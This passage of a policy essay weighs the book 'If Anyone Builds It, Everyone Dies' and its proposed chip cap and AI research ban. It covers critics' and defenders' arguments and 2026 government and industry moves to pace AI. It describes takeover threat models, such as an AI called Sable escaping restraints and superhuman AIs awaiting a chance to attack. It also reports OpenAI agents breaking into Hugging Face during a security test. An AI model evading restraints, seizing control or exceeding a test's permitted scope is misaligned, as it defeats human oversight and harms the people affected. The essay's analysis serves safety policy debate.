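His argument supports part of the book's plan, since the drug comparison suggests that a free country can register chip factories and inspect data centres, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. But drug regulation still allows pharmacies to sell Xanax, and the rest of the plan goes further than even the strictest ordinary regulation. It would close down the AI industry's main line of work, make it a crime to keep nine H100s at home, and forbid a branch of science.

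The MIRI researchers concede more than Alexander does. They write that a government could abuse centralised AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers, and they propose international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. Their main defence is that having no treaty would be worse, because they expect a private company would then build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history, if anyone can control it at all. Someone who does not expect superintelligence soon has less reason to accept the risk of government abuse.

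Alexander also argues that the United States already regulates AI chips in much the same way, and that hardly anyone noticed. His evidence is *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a set of rules published in January by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency. An exporter must show that the buyer screens its own customers and keeps the chips physically secure. The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

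These rules are narrower than Alexander makes them sound. They apply to licences for exporting chips to China and Macau, and they relaxed the previous policy, under which the bureau refused applications by default. They do not require American companies to register the chips they use in the United States.

A second set of rules took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rules also extend licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips sent there might end up elsewhere. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says it wants to stop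 companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments.

The United States therefore already tries to track who buys advanced chips abroad and who uses them remotely. That is a good part of what a treaty would need, and it weakens the claim that chip tracking requires a new kind of state. But the government wrote the November rules because controls on shipping had left a gap, and neither set of rules requires anyone to check what a chip computes or lets foreign inspectors into an American data centre.

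### Policing research

*If Anyone Builds It*'s draft treaty restricts five kinds of research:

- better or more efficient methods of creating leading AI models
- ways to train AI on scattered or consumer hardware
- kinds of AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- better chip designs

An international office would classify each project as "controlled" or "banned". Scientists could pursue controlled projects under supervision, but nobody could fund, teach or publish banned work. Each country would set penalties and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

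To check compliance, the office would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects and track where they lived and worked. It would also place auditors inside former AI companies. The MIRI researchers think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check medium-sized training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research.

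In the comments on Alexander's review, one reader argued that nuclear weapons are easier to police than AI. A bomb test causes tremors that can be detected on the other side of the world, but much of AI's progress consists of improvements to algorithms, and the reader doubted that anyone could monitor every programmer. Another replied that this would be unnecessary, because the authorities would only need to stop a programmer from spreading an idea or running it on a large cluster, both of which are much harder to hide than thinking of it.

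The first reader answered that some improvements, such as the reasoning models of the time, need little computing, since companies made those models mostly through post-training. The reader added that companies keep some of their best methods as trade secrets, so a programmer may need to tell only the boss about a new one. The defender replied that such a company would be running a criminal conspiracy, and that its employees would have good reason to expose it before the police did. The draft treaty would strengthen that incentive by protecting informants from retaliation and offering them and their families asylum.

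This reply is fairly strong for companies, because a business that wants to profit from a new method has to involve engineers, customers and investors, any of whom might talk. It is weaker for governments, as Biopreparat showed. It also doesn't answer the point about improvements that need little compute. One of the reader's examples was scaffolding, the software that lets a finished model use tools and work through long tasks. The draft's definition of restricted methods leaves out techniques that do not change a model's parameters, so much of this work would apparently stay legal even if it made existing AIs considerably more capable.

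Whether American courts would uphold a ban on publishing AI research is also uncertain. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated freedom of speech. A ban on publishing AI research would cover far more people than the nuclear law does, and someone would surely challenge it in court.

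A commenter in the 2026 discussion of Plan A expected more mundane trouble, and imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about making its AI more pleasant to use. Academics begin to suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry that an ocean data centre is harming fish. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method. Months later, signs emerge that the method makes AIs more inclined to scheme, and the president has to persuade other leaders to reverse its adoption while dealing with a war and an environmental conference.

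The commenter doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold in this way, and expects the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules to benefit. By contrast, "GPUs, fabs and EUV machines are physical objects", and the commenter trusts governments to control those. (Fabs are chip factories, and EUV machines are the equipment that only ASML makes.)

A twofold slowdown would fall well short of the decades the book calls for. At Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold progress a year, it would extend the life of the eight-chip cap in the earlier example from three years to six. If progress were threefold a year, the cap would last twelve to thirteen years with the slowdown.

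But the commenter was writing about Plan A, under which companies keep developing AI and officials must judge each new method. A ban is simpler to administer, because nobody could legally sell the improved Indian model. It would also remove most of the money and computing power that now drive research. A ban might therefore slow progress by much more than a factor of two, but nobody has shown how much more. Under the draft, officials would also still have to decide which projects to ban and which only to supervise.

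### Whether the plan could backfire

The plan might do harm if it were only partly enforced. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a LessWrong post whose title uses the book's initials, addresses readers who put the chance of disaster between 10 and 90 percent. For them, it matters who builds superintelligence and how. A ban that stopped careful companies but missed an underground laboratory could make the outcome worse. An approaching ban might also set off a frantic race to finish first.

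A commenter replied that a ban would make secret projects less likely to exist, because they would struggle to get chips and staff, but conceded that a badly designed ban might make them more likely to win. The commenter also argued that companies that already think they are losing to a competitor have the same motive to rush, and that some might behave better in the hope of showing that a ban was unnecessary. The commenter did not claim to know how these effects would balance out.

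The post's author and the commenter had a more basic disagreement about how hard superintelligence is to build. The author thinks it is relatively easy, so a small group could do it once the big companies stopped. The commenter expects it to need a great deal of computing, at least in the near term, and grants that the plan looks likely to backfire if it does not. On this question, the case for the plan depends on whether large clusters will remain necessary.

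The post's third worry is that a research ban would hamper safety research. Soares himself wrote in 2023 that researchers studying how AI models work internally should keep their results private if they could make AI much more capable. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft does not restrict safety research as such, and lets countries contribute money for it, but it restricts any better training method, whatever the motive. Another LessWrong commenter gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. It began as safety research and led to ChatGPT.

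The commenter who defended the plan thinks governments could handle this as they handle weapons research. Some fields of science already have classified branches with their own experts and literature. A safety researcher might need to qualify for access much as a physicist does at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Usually, only work on architectures, algorithms and hardware would need to be secret.

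Classification would let safety research continue, but it would also leave governments with secret methods that they could use if they left the treaty. Classified methods could also leak. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which still had to spend years producing the plutonium. But someone who stole an efficient way to train AI might need only the chips that the cap allows.

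## Whether milder measures would be enough

Even a cap that governments could enforce would be a mistake if milder measures reduced the danger nearly as much. Collier and MacAskill both think Yudkowsky and Soares have failed to rule this out. Collier argues from how AI will progress, while MacAskill argues mostly from what people could do in the meantime.

### Collier's argument from gradual progress

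Collier argues that the chip limits follow only from a particular set of beliefs, including that the danger will come from a single superintelligence that no other system can monitor or counter, and that this AI will improve its own code so well that how much hardware it has will hardly matter. She also thinks the book's certainty about extinction depends on a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from below human ability to far above it. Yet the book discusses fast takeoff in only two sentences of the introduction and never defends it.

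She adds that if progress is gradual, humanity will have more than one chance to get alignment right. The dangerous AIs would resemble earlier ones, so engineers could learn from those and from mistakes that did not kill everyone. She points out that AI has improved along fairly predictable lines. It has spent plenty of time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, though Yudkowsky once predicted it would spend almost none.

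Her claim about the chip limits is the weaker part of her argument. Human researchers already improve methods fast enough to make the eight-chip cap obsolete, so preventing superintelligence for several decades would require a low cap and a research ban even if no AI ever improved its own code. Gradual progress bears on whether the world needs to prevent superintelligence for that long, not on what preventing it would require.

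### Whether there is only one chance

Max Harms (2025), who works at MIRI, denies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's argument depends on a fast takeoff. Harms points to the story in the middle of the book, in which an AI called Sable takes over the world but cannot improve itself much until humans have already lost control. Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it this way on purpose, to show that their argument works without an intelligence explosion (AIs building better AIs ever faster). The argument does not depend on there being a single AI either, since the book also imagines thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right time to attack.

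Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), agrees with Harms and says that arguing with Collier's review feels like arguing with a phantom. He concedes that the years AI has spent between the intelligence levels of the village idiot and Einstein are a major source of hope. But he thinks that even the "slow" progress of recent years is so fast that humanity will effectively get one chance, and that it is ignoring the many warnings that come first.

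Harms compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have discovered late. Engineers have learned a lot from earlier spacecraft, but they still get only one attempt. Weaker AIs similarly offer practice on an easier problem, but if an AI able to take over the world has the wrong goals, nobody can try again, however gradually it arrived.

Collier replied in the comments that her wording had been too extreme when she tied the book to an intelligence explosion. She still thinks the story needs a "pretty radical discontinuity" between Sable and earlier AIs. Sable's engineers leave it thinking for sixteen hours overnight, and in that time it works out how to make itself smarter and get around its restraints, which none of its predecessors could do.

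Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that Sable results from three technical advances by human engineers, and that a similar number separated GPT-5 from GPT-4. Collier accepted a correction about one of the three advances but kept her main objection. She asked why the lessons from containing earlier AIs would be useless if Sable is just a stronger version of them. Habryka replied that safeguards must fail at some level of intelligence, and that many of his smartest friends have worked on the problem for years without solving it.

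Collier also doubts that intelligence alone is enough to take over the world. The biologists she has consulted are very sceptical that an AI could do the bioengineering in takeover stories without many slow experiments. She therefore expects a wide range of ability levels at which AIs outperform human experts but cannot defeat humanity by themselves. The outcome in that range would depend largely on how people respond.

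By the end of their discussion, Collier and Harms disagreed less than their essays suggest. Collier said she would agree with a book arguing that the risk is unacceptably high, and that she had meant only that gradual progress might save us. Harms agreed that the book does not prove that everyone would certainly die. But an unacceptably high risk could still justify a halt, so their agreement does not settle what governments should do.

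Another commenter went further than Collier and argued that there will be no single AI that engineers must get right, and that companies could correct the faults of each generation of AIs in the next. The commenter compared AIs to genetically enhanced people, who would gradually take over jobs, wealth and public office without staging a coup.

Someone replied that this might be harder to stop than a coup, because nothing would signal the last chance to act. The reply said that little of the stock market's value had depended on AI five years earlier, yet people in the same discussion were already citing market losses as a reason not to ban it. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to wait and see, since the danger may become clearer while the cost of stopping rises.

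Events in July 2026 gave both sides some support. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then found that for months it had been training models that had access to a shared message board, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026). This was the kind of survivable failure that Collier expects people to learn from, and OpenAI did slow its development. But it did not stop development, and it had not noticed the message board until the break-in.

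### MacAskill's objections and Bensinger's reply

In his review, MacAskill made three objections to the halt. He thinks it is extremely unlikely to happen. He also thinks it could do harm if governments carried it out badly, because stopping the leading companies would let others catch up, and more companies would then be racing if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment. Finally, he thinks the proposal distracts from technical and governance work that people could be doing now.

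If governments do want to ban something, MacAskill suggests banning only certain kinds of AI, such as those trained on long tasks, those with particular abilities, or those that act too independently. He also thinks the book skips the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He wants to use that period to put vast amounts of AI labour into alignment, with each generation of AI helping to align or control the next.

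Bensinger replied that calling a proposal unlikely can make it so, and that many ideas seem politically hopeless and then suddenly stop seeming that way. He argued that anyone who would support a halt under some condition should say so loudly, so that others can judge whether the condition holds. On narrower bans, he said that MIRI only wants to stop the race to superintelligence and does not object to self-driving cars or specialised medical AI.

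The main difference between the two proposals is that MIRI's draft treaty forbids large training runs unless they fall under an exception, while MacAskill would presumably allow them unless they fell into a banned category. Inspectors enforcing a ban on particular abilities would have to know before training what a model will be able to do, and the MIRI researchers say nobody can predict this confidently. Mowshowitz says MacAskill's narrower bans "don't technically work" but does not explain why. A ban on training AIs for long tasks might be easier to check than the others, because inspectors could look at the training itself.

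Bensinger uses the example of a ruler who says his general can never stage a coup because the general receives only one new soldier a day. The general will still eventually have enough soldiers. Tests of his loyalty before that day are weak evidence of what he will do afterwards, because a coup had no chance of success when he was tested. Even if the ruler could read the general's mind and train him to stop thinking about a coup, the training would have to keep working once a coup became possible.

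The army example is a good answer to anyone who thinks slow growth is safe in itself, but a weaker one to MacAskill, who relies on what people do while the army grows. They might learn to test generals better, get help from loyal ones, or stop sending soldiers. Bensinger expects little from the first two, because he thinks that in a race to superintelligence, humans and AIs below the superhuman level would make essentially no progress on alignment. An AI too weak to notice that its goals differ from ours would probably also be too weak to do the research, and a stronger one would have reason not to help. The remaining option, to stop sending soldiers, requires the power to halt AI development.

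### What MacAskill actually supports

Bensinger at first read MacAskill as more or less telling governments to sit back, and as opposing compute monitoring. Habryka thought this reading relied too heavily on one paragraph. He took MacAskill to mean that an immediate global ban with crude tools, such as a limit of eight GPUs, was unlikely and could easily backfire. He guessed that MacAskill would support monitoring and even conditional pauses.

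Shlegeris was blunter, and told Bensinger that he had at first taken the summary for a "ridiculous straw man". He explained that MacAskill expects things to have a fair chance of going well even if AI companies are not very careful, so his relative optimism does not come from trusting them. Bensinger admitted he had been overconfident, but complained that a review with more than 100,000 views should have mentioned how much the two sides agreed on.

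MacAskill then confirmed most of what Habryka and Shlegeris had said. He supports compute monitoring and thinks the option of slowing AI down later would be extremely valuable. He wants to try "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many measures that each help a little, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He puts the existential risk from AI at between 1 and 10 percent. He expects that once AI has fully automated AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at current rates, though he gives a much larger acceleration a 10 to 20 percent chance.

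For now, MacAskill leans slightly towards speeding AI up, although he keeps changing his mind. He thinks that if AI automated research sooner, the world would have fewer chips at that point, which would limit how far software improvements could advance AI. Building chips takes longer than improving software, and chips are easier to control. He also thinks that earlier progress would make society pay attention sooner.

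The book's plan is based on the same fact, that hardware is easier to control than ideas, but its conclusion is almost the opposite. MacAskill's reasoning also implies that a cap without an effective research ban would be dangerous. Methods would keep improving while the chips were under inspection, so progress could be very sudden if the treaty collapsed. But speeding up leaves less time for alignment research before AI automates its own development.

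MacAskill's evidence that the book's message distracts from better measures is thin. He describes a conversation with someone who took AI takeover seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. This person equated AI safety with stopping AI, considered that hopeless, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guesses that Yudkowsky's article in *Time* was a big factor. One potential donor on this scale matters a great deal, but nobody knows how many others the same message has persuaded.

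The remaining disagreement is mainly about what present work can achieve. Bensinger considers it relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that it is insufficient, since near-human AIs might help and people might gain time by controlling AIs or making deals with them. He sees no good argument that only a global moratorium would meaningfully reduce the risk.

One EA Forum commenter asked why anyone should be confident that present work will be enough. MacAskill does not have to claim that it will, because his strategy needs only measures that reduce the risk somewhat, but he then has to accept whatever risk is left. Another reply gave 0.1 percent as a comfortable level of risk, far below the low end of MacAskill's range. So the two sides would still disagree about how much risk is acceptable even if they agreed on how much the smaller measures help.

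### Smaller measures and the larger demand

Shlegeris thinks the book's biggest gap is its treatment of the years before superintelligence. He has some sympathy for the claim that everyone would die if someone built a superintelligence with today's methods in a world like today's. But he expects a different world by then, with much stronger AIs and researchers who are used to seeing them misbehave. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that these changes will not affect the outcome, but he thinks they give little argument for that confidence. He expects the changes to provide many opportunities to reduce the risk, and thinks most effort should go into using those opportunities. He therefore finds incremental measures much more promising than a halt.

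Mowshowitz's position is in between. One critic had compared Yudkowsky and Soares to a watchman who insists on the strongest defences against dragons and rejects all cheaper ones. Mowshowitz answered that this depends on whether the cheaper defences stop dragons. Yudkowsky and Soares think they don't, so it makes sense for them to demand what they think would work. Mowshowitz himself believes smaller changes matter, and says people who agree should pursue them while making clear that they would support the larger demand. This is somewhat inconsistent with his remark in the same article that he does not endorse the book's "extreme" demand.

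He calls the choice "a math problem". In a simple version, suppose a halt would remove 90 percent of the risk, while a package of smaller measures would remove 10 percent and has an even chance of adoption. The package then removes 5 percent of the risk on average, so campaigning for the halt removes more only if the campaign has more than about a 5.6 percent chance of success. If the smaller measures would remove just 1 percent, that threshold falls to about 0.56 percent.

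The size of the original risk does not affect this comparison, because it multiplies both sides equally. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and someone who puts it at 95 percent should therefore make the same choice if they agree on the other numbers. The calculation leaves out the downsides of a halt, which are harder to justify when the risk is small. It also leaves out the possibility of campaigning for both a halt and milder measures.

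By August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Mowshowitz had moved closer to supporting a pause. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving had argued that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a leading company, even if the others carried on. Mowshowitz did not agree yet, but said he was much less confident in his disagreement than two weeks earlier. Among milder measures, he was most interested in requiring safety cases, in which a company must argue that its system is safe. He thought moderate prudence was far better than none, but probably not enough if superintelligence arrives in the form he expects.

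### Political feasibility in 2026

In September 2025, MacAskill called the halt extremely unlikely. Since then, governments and AI companies have become much more willing to talk about controlling the pace of AI, but the measures they discuss are closer to his than to the book's.

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they want the US government to help build tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no company thinks it can risk slowing down alone.

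The signatories support having a way to slow AI development, but many do not want to use it yet. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed, said the slowdown he has in mind would be temporary and that AI would still progress much faster than it does today.

Senator Bernie Sanders demanded an immediate pause in August. He reminded OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that each had promised to stop development if its AI became too dangerous to manage. Days earlier, OpenAI had declared that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold. OpenAI locked the model down and took extra precautions but, according to Mowshowitz, had no interest in an extended pause. This is a bad sign for milder plans that rely on companies to stop themselves.

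The US government has gone further in practice than its own rules. An executive order in June set up a voluntary review of leading models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as de facto licensing.

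A government that can do this could probably enforce stricter rules. But the review covers the release of models, and the danger the book describes begins before release. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim quotes Dave Kasten's observation that Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally for about a month before the government knew of it.

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. None of this would require a halt or a compute cap.

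On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman still think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, so their limits would rise over time, whereas the book's cap would have to fall as methods improved.

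A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity to measure such limits, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity is lower the better a model predicts text. In principle, a perplexity limit avoids the main weakness of a compute cap, because no one could get around the limit by training more efficiently.

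Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

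MacAskill's own proposal is also conditional. In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (2026), he suggests using technical benchmarks to define a threshold for the start of an intelligence explosion. Once a panel of experts confirmed that AI had crossed it, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and call an international convention. Without the pause, at the rate he expects after automation, companies would make as much progress in that month as they ordinarily make in three to five. The pause would give governments a chance to negotiate, but they would have to prepare most of the agreement beforehand.

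Cost remains an obstacle to all these plans. Collier said the book's policies would wreck the world economy, but Harms objected that people could keep using existing AIs and would only miss out on future gains. A commenter on his post estimated that more than 10 percent of the value of the S&P 500 depended on AI, and expected a ban to cause a large market crash and perhaps a small recession. Another commenter thought milder plans would have similar, though probably smaller, effects if they also stopped or slowed AI, and gave the example of a plan from Shlegeris's group, Redwood Research, to let AI speed up research thirtyfold and then stop until someone solves alignment.
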